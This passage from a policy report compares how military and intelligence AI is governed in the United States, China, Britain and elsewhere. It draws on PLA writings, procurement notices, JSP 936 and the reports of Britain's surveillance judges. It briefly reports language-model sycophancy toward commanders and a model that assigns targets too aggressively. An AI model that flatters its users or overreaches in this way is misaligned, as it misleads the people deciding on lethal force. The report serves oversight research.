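| Ordinary court | Very little, since the model did not flag her | The people it flagged do not know |
| Freedom-of-information request | Nothing safely; a reporter would have to guess what to ask for | The agency withholds the records as classified |
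| Press | Leak | She could go to prison |

The inspector general is a whistleblower's best route to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether an urgent concern is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to Congress. This process failed in 2019, when the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump and Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers disagreed. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told the intelligence committees it existed.

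She would also have trouble proving her case. Suppose 12 of the 40 Americans in her queue belong to one religious group. A model that ignored religion would flag about that many if the group made up 30 percent of the people whose messages it read, but 12 would be alarming if the group made up only 3 percent. She sees only her own queue, so someone with access to the full logs and some skill in statistics would have to make the comparison. The 2024 Framework no longer requires such checks, so she may find that nobody made them.

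### How much the cleared overseers see

Defenders of the present system argue that the public doesn't need to see secret programs because its representatives do. Overseers with security clearances can read the contracts, question the operators and demand changes without warning an enemy. Publicity can make oversight worse, since agencies will tell less to a committee that leaks. The best evidence for this view is the surveillance court, which learned about the filtering tools and restricted them in secret, without any target having to find out.

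But the same episode weakens the claim that these bodies see everything. The FBI's tool was not tracked as required until Justice Department officials discovered it, and similar tools were again in dispute in 2026. Overseers see what agencies show them and what they know to ask for, and with AI it is hard to know what to ask. A committee that has read an entire contract may still not think to ask whether updates to a model changed whom it flags.

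Congress has ordered a good deal of reporting on AI, so the Brennan Center somewhat overstates the case when it argues that a lack of transparency has let military AI escape meaningful scrutiny by legislators as well as the public. But outsiders cannot tell whether anyone delivers the reports, and lawmakers face few political consequences for failing to follow up. Inspectors and board members are also less independent than they were before 2025, because the president has shown that he will fire them and the courts have not reinstated those he fired.

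Oversight of sources, targets and live operations has to be secret, but secret oversight is not enough by itself. Congress could improve it cheaply by giving each intelligence committee a few machine-learning engineers with security clearances and direct access to test logs. Congress could also require the Pentagon to publish a list of the AI reports it owes Congress, with the date it delivered each one. The list would reveal no military secrets, and voters could see which reports were late.

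## What Chinese military writings and rules say

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, a small group of top officials chaired by Xi Jinping. The public has learned a good deal about the Pentagon's AI from lawsuits, audits and leaks, but it has no similar way to learn about the PLA's. China has also published no counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore study what Chinese officers write, what military units try to buy and what diplomats promise. These sources show much more about what the PLA wants from AI and what its specialists fear than about the rules its officers must follow.

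### What each source can prove

The table ranks the main sources roughly by their authority over a Chinese officer.

| Source | Standing | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Military Commission regulations | Binding on the whole PLA | What officers must do | The full text is often secret |
| *Science of Military Strategy* and similar textbooks | Teaching texts from the PLA's top academies | How senior officers learn to think about war | They bind nobody and age quickly |
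| PLA Daily commentary | The commission's own newspaper | Which positions the leadership allows in print | Officers may believe or do something else |
| Journal articles | The authors' views, within the limits of censorship | Which problems specialists see | Authors may not know about secret programs, or may not discuss them |
| Procurement notices | Official requests from particular units | What a unit wanted on a given date | The product may never have worked or entered service |
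| Diplomatic papers | The government's position toward other countries | What China will promise abroad | Outsiders cannot see whether the promise became a military order |

The most authoritative texts are the hardest to obtain. In November 2020, the PLA announced trial use of a new outline for joint operations but kept the text secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it limits what AI may decide. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the PLA had also released no official guidance on its concepts for AI-enabled war.

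Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University wrote about war and artificial general intelligence in an essay available in English as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so senior officers have good reason to read the essay. But it is not policy, so commanders don't have to follow it, and the PLA could take the opposite view without repealing anything.

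News reports can blur the difference between a regulation and a common view. Chen writes in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that China forbids AI from leading its armed forces. Researchers at the National Defense University gave their "virtual commander" supreme command in computer war games but confined it to a laboratory. The ban could be an unpublished regulation, or Chen could be summarizing the view, common in Chinese military writing, that people must command. The difference matters because a common view might not bind other laboratories as a regulation would.

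### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization supplies advanced machinery, and informatization connects forces through networks and data. "Intelligentization" adds AI, which is supposed to find patterns in the data and help commanders act before the enemy does. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, but Bresnick describes the official definitions of the term as purposely vague.

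Many Chinese strategists expect to win future wars by paralyzing the networks, sensors and headquarters that an enemy's forces rely on to work together. In a war over Taiwan, AI might combine sonar and satellite data to locate an American submarine, then suggest which ship or aircraft should attack it. Chinese writers hope such tools will let the PLA overtake the US military, although most of those Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead.

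Some Chinese military writers expect people to make fewer and fewer decisions. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, of which 132 discussed intelligentization. Some writers foresaw three phases, in which a language model would first help a commander find similar battles in history, then draft reconnaissance plans and whole operations, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. Others insisted that people would always decide who wins. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, concluded that the PLA knows the dangers of AI well but is betting that AI will create new forms of war.

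### Fears in the technical journals

Bresnick's study is a useful baseline because it covers what specialists wrote for one another before chatbots shifted the discussion. Bresnick searched a large Chinese academic database for papers from 2020 to 2022, read 130 relevant articles in full, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, defense-industry staff 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had other affiliations or listed none.

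| Concern | What the authors described | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Users cannot see why a model recommends something | An officer cannot tell whether a model flagged a ship for its shape or for the weather in the picture |
| Poor data | Some records exist only on paper, and China has not fought a war in over four decades | A model trained on exercises expects an enemy that follows the exercise script |
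| Deception | Enemies can use camouflage and decoys or tamper with training data | Plywood launchers draw missiles away from real ones |
| Escalation | Fast, mistaken judgments could start or widen a war | A false alarm leads to a strike before leaders can check it |
| Loss of control | People may be unable to predict or stop a system | A drone swarm keeps attacking after jamming cuts its radio link |

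Chinese military writers also worried about testing. They thought it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and they complained of high costs and missing standards. Some recommended standard test data for AI-guided missiles and special test sites for unmanned equipment. Others wanted every supplier to test its own part before engineers combined the parts. American testers have similar problems, but the PLA has less recent combat data to test with.

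The study has some weaknesses. Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA lacked it, because open criticism can damage a career in China. This inference is reasonable, but an author may also recommend more of something the PLA already has. Six of the seven published keyword pairs concerned deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so the search favored papers by people who already worry about those subjects. Bresnick wrote in CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* that many Chinese experts feared rapid, uncontrollable and even nuclear escalation. Many clearly did, but a sample of papers on military logistics, for example, would probably contain fewer of them.

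### Newer warnings about language models

According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), an article in the PLA's newspaper on New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI should help commanders with data analysis, simulation and planning but could not replace them. It called for AI to remain a tool under human judgment so that someone stayed accountable.

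Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, ran a keyword search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But the newspaper's articles on AI also increased, from 967 to 2,513, so the share of them containing this message rose only from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. Most of the increase therefore reflects the growth in writing about AI.

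In 2026 a PLA Daily writer called sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat" to command decisions (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). If a general expects an enemy landing in the north, a sycophantic model may find reasons to agree and overlook signs of a landing in the south. A human staff might make the same mistake, but the general may trust the model more because it seems to have no career reason to agree with him.

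PLA researchers have raised more specific doubts about the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight models. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* summarized several of their papers. Experts at an artillery and air-defense academy thought R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and the "more compact" V3 was better suited to them. But they warned that V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size, so the researchers may have meant a reduced version.

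Evaluators at defense research institutes found that response times varied, results were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and samples were too small for firm conclusions. Others feared that unexplained recommendations would weaken human oversight of lethal operations. Supporters of wide use proposed verification across several sites, digital watermarks and stronger login checks. These safeguards would help against tampering and intruders but do little about a model that assigns targets too aggressively.

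### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement notices are closer to practice than essays are. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and an OpenAI model to identify the requests, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest, recognize targets, produce deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. None of the requests concerned a major weapons system, and many were for small sums, which suggests they were experiments.

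The requests are no longer online, and CSET omitted citations to individual documents because the documents are sensitive. CSET invites readers to ask about sources, but an outsider cannot easily check a translation or read the full text of a quoted request.

Contract awards show that a unit actually chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related awards over the same two years among 1,560 organizations, only 338 of which won more than one. The PLA would find it hard to hold so many one-time suppliers to a single safety standard, even if it had such a standard.

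Chinese language models appear in the notices from at least October 2024:

| Date | What the buyers wanted | Models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to adapt and run on a military office network | GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures | DeepSeek and Qwen |
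| August 2025 | Translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek and Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |

The 2025 examples come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The others come from a report by two US House committees, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Both groups used the notices to argue for tighter restrictions on Chinese technology or on China's access to American chips, so they had reason to pick striking cases. The committees also cited a July 10 cyber-range notice that used the same attack phrases as the March 2025 request. If the two were stages of one project, counting notices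 would overstate the number of projects.

It is hard to tell how common such purchases are. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of notices over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. The PLA's purchasing platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million over six months. But a military may not need to publish a notice if it downloads a free model and runs it on computers it already owns.

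Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, describes a patent application from a state-owned defense institute for an intelligence model that would learn from intercepted signals, satellite data and reports from human sources. The application shows only that someone designed the system. If the institute built it, the model itself would be a secret worth stealing, because users might get it to reveal parts of the human-source reports it learned from.

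Open weights also leave the supplier with less control. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and decline to supply its next model, but DeepSeek cannot keep the PLA from running or modifying weights it has already released. However, American testers can download the same weights and look for weaknesses, which worries some PLA researchers. An attack that works on the public version might fail on a heavily modified military one, but it would still give an attacker a good place to start.

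### Whether the tenders ask for tests

Some buyers set standards that a tester could check. One request specified cameras that could identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 percent accuracy, and others specified an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 30 million independent trials without an error to support the second figure. They would struggle to find enough truly different images, even though a computer might process that many within a contract of three to six months. A request for deepfake detection also required three benchmark datasets.

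The requests for tools to support commanders are more worrying. Probasco and colleagues describe buyers who wanted fast responses and highly reliable communications, but report no limit on how often a tool may recommend the wrong target. The buyers may have put such limits in classified attachments, or CSET may have left them out. The researchers had no information on how well any system performed in tests or in use.

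Security requirements are easier to find. The buyers in May 2026 wanted all four model families to work entirely offline, and many notices require Chinese technology. Many requests also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, a crude check of their reliability. A model that meets all these conditions could still give bad advice, as could one that meets the Pentagon's security authorization requirements.

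Short contracts can help or harm safety. They let a unit try a tool for four months and drop it if it fails, having spent little to learn that it doesn't work, but a unit that must show quick results may try the tool only on easy cases. Outsiders can't tell which is more common without the acceptance reports, which the PLA does not publish.

### Civilian rules and diplomatic promises

China regulates civilian AI more closely than most countries do, but these rules mostly do not cover the military. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude organizations that use the technology internally, such as the PLA when it runs a model on an office network. China's Data Security Law and Cybersecurity Law leave the protection of military data and military networks to the Central Military Commission. The civilian rules that require labels on AI-generated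 images and video concern online services in China, so they would do little to restrain a military unit that makes deepfakes for viewers in Taiwan.

The civilian rules may still affect the PLA indirectly. DeepSeek and Alibaba train their models to satisfy Chinese censors, and the PLA's copies of those models keep the effects of that training. A model that avoids sensitive topics might leave something important out of a report on Taiwanese politics. The PLA's engineers could retrain it, but only if they noticed the omission.

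China's main diplomatic statement on regulating military AI is a position paper from December 2021. It urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, to keep weapons under human control and to make sure people could halt them at any time. It also called for better safety assessment and clear human responsibility. The paper contained no tests, reporting duties or penalties, and it addressed other countries as much as the PLA.

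A Chinese working paper from 2022 was more specific and less restrictive. It distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and listed five features of the unacceptable kind: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, few militaries would want to build one. A drone that chose and killed its own targets but had an off switch would not meet the definition, though the Pentagon's directive would normally require senior review of the same drone.

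American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bresnick found that the meeting exposed tensions but called it a step in the right direction. When Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons that November, they did not say how either side could verify the other's compliance. Their commitment, like the ban in the Senate's defense bill, covers only the decision to use the weapons, but some of the writers Bresnick reviewed worried about AI in early-warning systems. If software wrongly reported 20 incoming missiles, a human leader making the final decision could still start a war by mistake.

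Later talks have had to compete with trade for attention. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick noted reports that chip restrictions might come up when Trump and Xi met in Beijing the next month. Probasco and colleagues thought it unlikely that the governments would make binding commitments on AI that advises commanders, but hoped that discussion could produce minimum technical standards. By early December, neither government had published a way to verify the nuclear commitment.

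### The Party as overseer

The PLA has overseers, but they all belong to the same chain of authority. Political commissars share leadership of larger units with the military commanders, and party committees make important decisions collectively. Critics say this slows decisions and undermines military professionalism. Yuhan Lim, a Singapore Army major, argues in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026) that a well-designed version of the commissar system could tie military action more closely to political goals.

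A commissar might act as a second check on a rash recommendation from software. This would help if the commissar knew how the model fails, but it would add little if the commissar and the commander both trusted a faulty model. The commissar's job centers on political work and loyalty, and there is no public evidence that commissars examine test results.

Discipline inspectors investigate corruption and disobedience, and since 2023 they have helped Xi remove many senior commanders. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint operations. According to Jaehwan Lim, by August only two of the commission's seven seats were filled, one by Xi and the other by a career discipline inspector.

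Lim argues that the purges could corrupt the data that some military AI depends on. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report only success. Suppose ten battalions have 40 tanks each, and each reports that 36 are ready when only 28 are. A planning model that used these reports would include 360 working tanks in its plan when there are only 280, and testers who checked the plan against the same reports would find nothing wrong. Models that mainly use radar or sonar data would be much less affected by false reports.

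The commission knows about false reporting. Its disciplinary rules from late 2025 warn against "fabricated training results", and inspectors could improve the data by punishing fabrication. PLA Daily published more than 300 articles linking AI to data quality over the period Lim studied, but Lim found none that connected the fear of purges with bad data for military AI. The newspaper is probably not allowed to print that connection, since the purges are Xi's, though perhaps nobody there has seen it.

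Chinese secrecy law keeps most problems from becoming public. A broader counterespionage law took effect in 2023, and a 2024 revision of the state secrets law extended controls to "work secrets", material that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. A Chinese engineer who told a reporter that a targeting model misidentified fishing boats could face prison, as an American leaker could. But the American could first go to an inspector general or to Congress, while the Chinese engineer can complain to superiors, commissars or discipline inspectors, who all answer to the Party.

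Nobody outside this system can force officials to answer questions. The Party leads China's courts, and the military has its own courts. The rules on public access to government information apply to administrative agencies, not the PLA. The constitution makes the head of the Central Military Commission responsible to the legislature, the National People's Congress, but does not require the commission to report on its work, as the civilian government must. Chinese newspapers could not publish an investigation like those into the Minab strike without official permission.

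Party control could still produce strict rules. Xi fears disloyal commanders and might also distrust software that acted without orders. A ban from the commission could take effect across the PLA much faster than Congress can pass a law. But only the Party would know whether officers obeyed the ban, and it could drop the ban without telling anyone.

### Restraint, reassurance or faster adoption

The Chinese warnings may mean that the PLA sincerely intends to keep AI under tight control. PLA Daily has repeated for eight years that commanders decide, even as its enthusiasm for AI has grown. Officers also have a personal interest in defending this principle, because software that commands would make them less important. Lim treats the repetition as an institutional commitment but not as proof of what officers believe.

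The warnings could also be read as an attempt to reassure foreigners. That reading fits the diplomatic papers, which China wrote for other governments. It fits the journal articles poorly, because Chinese specialists wrote them in Chinese for one another, and a complaint about paper records does not make the PLA look responsible. PLA Daily is harder to judge because its main readers are Chinese soldiers, but its editors know that foreign analysts read it too.

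The warnings may also help speed adoption, since soldiers will not use tools they distrust. The writers in Bresnick's sample asked for better data, partnerships with companies, common standards and more test sites, which supports this view. Bresnick found at least one who explicitly urged caution in applying military AI, but they generally favored building the next generation of systems. The writer who warned about sycophancy also wanted the PLA to counter the problem and did not propose giving up language models.

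The evidence fits this third reading best, though it allows for some restraint. Chinese specialists seem to worry, as American ones do, that unreliable AI will lose battles, hit the wrong people or start wars, and they want to make it more reliable so that the PLA can use more of it. Human control may then weaken in practice even if the rules still require it. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI advice as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Inexperienced officers are the least likely to overrule the machine, and even some experienced American staff reportedly trusted Maven too much.

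Better evidence could separate the readings:

| Evidence | If the restraint is real | If the warnings mainly serve adoption or reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for tools that advise commanders | They require human approval and set error limits, and buyers reject tools that fail | They reward speed, and units field tools that failed |
| Exercises | Commanders earn credit for overruling bad advice | Evaluators mark down commanders who slow the software |
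| Regulations | The commission issues binding limits and punishes violations | Limits appear only in newspapers and diplomatic papers |
| Chinese and English statements | The promises match | The English promises are stronger |

Most of this is secret, but researchers could start with documents they already have. CSET could calculate what share of the PLA purchase requests it has collected for tools that advise commanders require a person's approval before the system acts, and compare 2023 with later years. If the share stayed near zero while PLA Daily kept publishing promises of human control, those promises would look much less credible.

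## Britain, other allies and international commitments

Unlike the PLA, Britain's armed forces have public rules for AI. An outside body with judges, inspectors and technical advisers oversees the intelligence agencies, and a civilian institute publishes tests of commercial models. Other democracies divide these jobs differently. Treaties and declarations add little, because most either exclude national security or leave each government to check its own compliance.

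### Who approves military AI in Britain

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, covers programs that recognize objects in surveillance pictures, tools that suggest courses of action to commanders, and language models in personnel systems. It excludes web search, predictive text and low-risk uses of ordinary office assistants. This wide scope avoids a gap in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, because a model that ranks targets for an officer's approval comes under the British rules whether or not lawyers consider it part of a weapon.

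JSP 936 has no list of banned systems. The ministry says a system's acceptability depends on how it does its job, and expects that developers could make most ideas acceptable. It requires "meaningful human control", but how much human involvement that means varies with the context. In practice the phrase is about as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the American directive.

Each major defense organization, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has to ensure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. When a system moves from developers to troops, the receiving organization's officer must understand and accept its risks. Every use of AI also gets a risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity and determines who must approve the project:

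| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organization itself, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |

The Pentagon's senior review applies only to certain autonomous weapons. In Britain, a personnel system could also need top-level approval if it might wrongly end thousands of careers.

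The rating can understate risk because it measures the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose a targeting tool would be a critical risk without any checks. If the project team plans for an officer to review each recommendation, it might rate the remaining risk as moderate, and the Army itself could then approve the tool. But an officer with 50 targets to review in an hour may approve nearly all of them, which leaves the real risk close to critical. Basing the rating on how well the safeguards worked in realistic trials would be safer. The ministry gives AI that helps apply physical force "special attention", but the same rating determines whether such a project must go to its central AI policy unit. The rating method is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which the ministry has not made generally available to the public.

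Staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and keep it out until officials at the right level have reviewed it. Each organization's board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check.

JSP 936 sets stricter rules for using foreign AI than for sharing British AI with allies. Before British forces use a foreign model, the responsible officer "must" be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own AI with an ally, the officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with that policy. In JSP 936, "must" marks a duty and "should" marks good practice.

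It is harder to tell how far the ministry follows these rules. It admitted in 2024 that JSP 936 was in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the first to try the rules, and include a warning that training and technical assurance would cost money. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major organization had appointed its officer by the time the Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The appointments do not show whether any officer has stopped a project.

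### The judges who oversee British intelligence

The ministry enforces JSP 936, its own rulebook, but the intelligence agencies have a more independent overseer. Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and up to 15 Judicial Commissioners oversee more than 600 public authorities that can use covert powers, according to *Investigatory Powers*, a page from his office (IPCO). These authorities include MI5, which works inside Britain, MI6, which works abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. For the most intrusive powers, a minister normally signs a warrant and a judge must then approve it. Leveson also has inspectors, unlike the American surveillance court.

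IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts 363,656 warrants and authorizations in 2024, and 13 refusals by judges. Most were requests for communications data, such as records of who called whom, and judges rarely see these requests. Judges considered about 7,900 applications and refused roughly one in 600. Eight of the 13 refusals concerned warrants to hack particular devices. Judges also asked for more information in 93 cases and approved most of them afterward. The low refusal rate could mean that agencies apply carefully or that judges defer to them, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

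In March 2025, IPCO (2025) set out which uses of AI it would examine. These include AI that helps agencies apply for covert powers, carry out surveillance, analyze the results, or manage what they keep and share. AI features in ordinary commercial software also count. The commissioner mainly wants to know whether AI lets agencies investigate more people or intrude further into the lives of those who are not targets. In 2024, judges approved 158 warrants for bulk personal datasets, which are collections of records mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. New models could make the data far more revealing over the years without any change to the wording of such a warrant.

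The judges get technical help from the Technology Advisory Panel, which Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes as a six-member group that includes academics and former spies. Its members joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ in 2024. They also wrote a framework for judging whether a use of AI is proportionate, which IPCO announced in spring 2025 (IPCO 2025). Congress has no similar panel for American intelligence. But the British panel's advice cannot bind the judges, and much of it is too sensitive to publish, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*.

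Leveson's office also depends on the government for money, documents and permission to publish. Its budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, and the office warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show the office certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the office did not get them until September 2024. The prime minister decides whether the annual report can appear in full. Leveson submitted the 2024 report in July 2025, and Parliament published it that December.

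The report for 2025 came out on October 29, 2026. According to Martin's *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (2026), GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and other storage devices, some of which may hold intercepted data. GCHQ had also wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism. Police or border officers stopped five people at ports or airports, copied their devices and took their biometrics. GCHQ's method for discovering new suspects was unreliable because an internet application worked in an unusual way. No AI is publicly known to have been involved, but an AI model could similarly work well on common applications and fail on a rare one that nobody had tested. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) counts four errors in 2025 that met the official definition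 of "serious". There were none in 2024.

Even an overseer with inspectors relies on what agencies say about themselves. In July 2026 Leveson found that MI5 had misled courts about a neo-Nazi informant, and the government promised tighter oversight, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone who contributed to its witness statements understood their duties, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*. An account of how an AI model behaves would involve at least as many people before it reached a judge.

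The campaign group Privacy International argues that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". Its report *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* is right that they are exempt from many ordinary rules, but the quoted claim understates the oversight by judges and inspectors. The report also relies partly on assumptions drawn from other countries, so its list of uses shows what British agencies probably do. Its argument about gaps in the law is stronger. The commissioner's interest in AI is tied to covert powers, so a model that drafts assessments from diplomatic reports might never come to his attention.

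### The institute that still publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute does a job similar to CAISI's. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasize crime and national security. Developers voluntarily give it access to models, often before release. The institute works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and the defense ministry's science laboratory. In 2026 the new Burnham government abolished the science and technology department, which originally housed the institute, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*.

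The institute has kept publishing despite closer ties with security agencies. It gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 7 and 65 percent, and the simulated network had no active defenders. But the institute named a new American model and published a figure that outsiders could question, without explaining how to repeat the attack.

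The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million in funding, has the narrower purpose of studying how enemies might attack AI systems and how to protect them. It brings together GCHQ, the institute, the defense laboratory and universities, but does not regulate the agencies' own models. In October, Khanna (2026) reported the launch of MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*. The centre does not appear to be intended to regulate those models either.

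### Canada and Israel

Canada splits the work that Leveson's office does in Britain between two bodies. The Intelligence Commissioner decides whether to approve certain authorizations before agencies act on them, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report*. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examines what agencies did afterward. It can follow an activity across every federal department, and in early 2026 it began a review of how security agencies use and govern AI. This reach is useful for overseeing AI systems that involve more than one agency. If border officials trained a model and an intelligence service used it to choose suspects, the reviewers could examine both the training and the use, whereas an American inspector general normally sees only one agency's records. However, the reviewers' recommendations are not binding.

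In Israel, the public has learned about military AI mostly from journalists. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The system was reportedly wrong in about 10 percent of several hundred cases checked, which would mean up to 3,700 people were marked by mistake if that rate held for the whole list.

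The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must verify every target independently. Software that combines records can also score people, so this description does not settle the dispute. The army had described another system, the Gospel, as a way to produce targets quickly. No independent auditor has published a test of either system, so outsiders cannot confirm the reported error rate or 20-second review time.

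Microsoft provided one of the few outside checks by a supplier in September 2025, when it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records without reading the customer's data. It could do this because the unit was using Microsoft's own cloud, not an isolated network.

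### What European law leaves out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain, the United States and the EU signed in September 2024, excludes national defense. It also lets countries leave out activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that such activities still respect human rights law.

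Suppose a company sells one face-recognition program to the police and the intelligence service of an EU country that has joined the convention:

| Activity | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the program to both | Applies | Applies, in a form the country chooses |
| Police search for a burglar | Applies | Applies |
| The intelligence service searches for a foreign spy | Does not apply | The country can leave it out |
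| The army identifies fighters abroad | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The difficulty comes when police and intelligence officers work together. In a joint counterterrorism team, a detective and an intelligence analyst might search for the same face. The Act would cover the detective's search but probably not the analyst's. If the analyst passed on a false match, the police could arrest someone based on a search outside the Act's safeguards.

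A government could try to avoid the Act by labeling the whole program "national security". The EU's top court ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. But that case concerned the duties of telephone and internet companies, so the ruling may not apply to software that an agency runs itself.

Older human rights law has more force in national security cases, which the AI Act leaves out but the European Court of Human Rights can rule on. In 2021 the court found that Britain's former system of bulk interception had violated privacy, partly because no independent body approved the warrants. But the campaigners had filed their case nearly eight years earlier, and an intelligence agency might replace its AI models many times in that period.

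### Promises between governments

In December 2026 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for a global agreement on AI, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Governments have already made several agreements on military AI, none of them legally binding:

| Agreement | Who joined | What it promises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 countries, including Britain but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing and a way to switch systems off | Nobody |
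| Summit in The Hague, 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Responsible use, in general terms | Nobody |
| Summit in Seoul, 2024 | 61, including the United States but not China | Human responsibility, and human control over nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| Summit in A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China | Clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing | Nobody |

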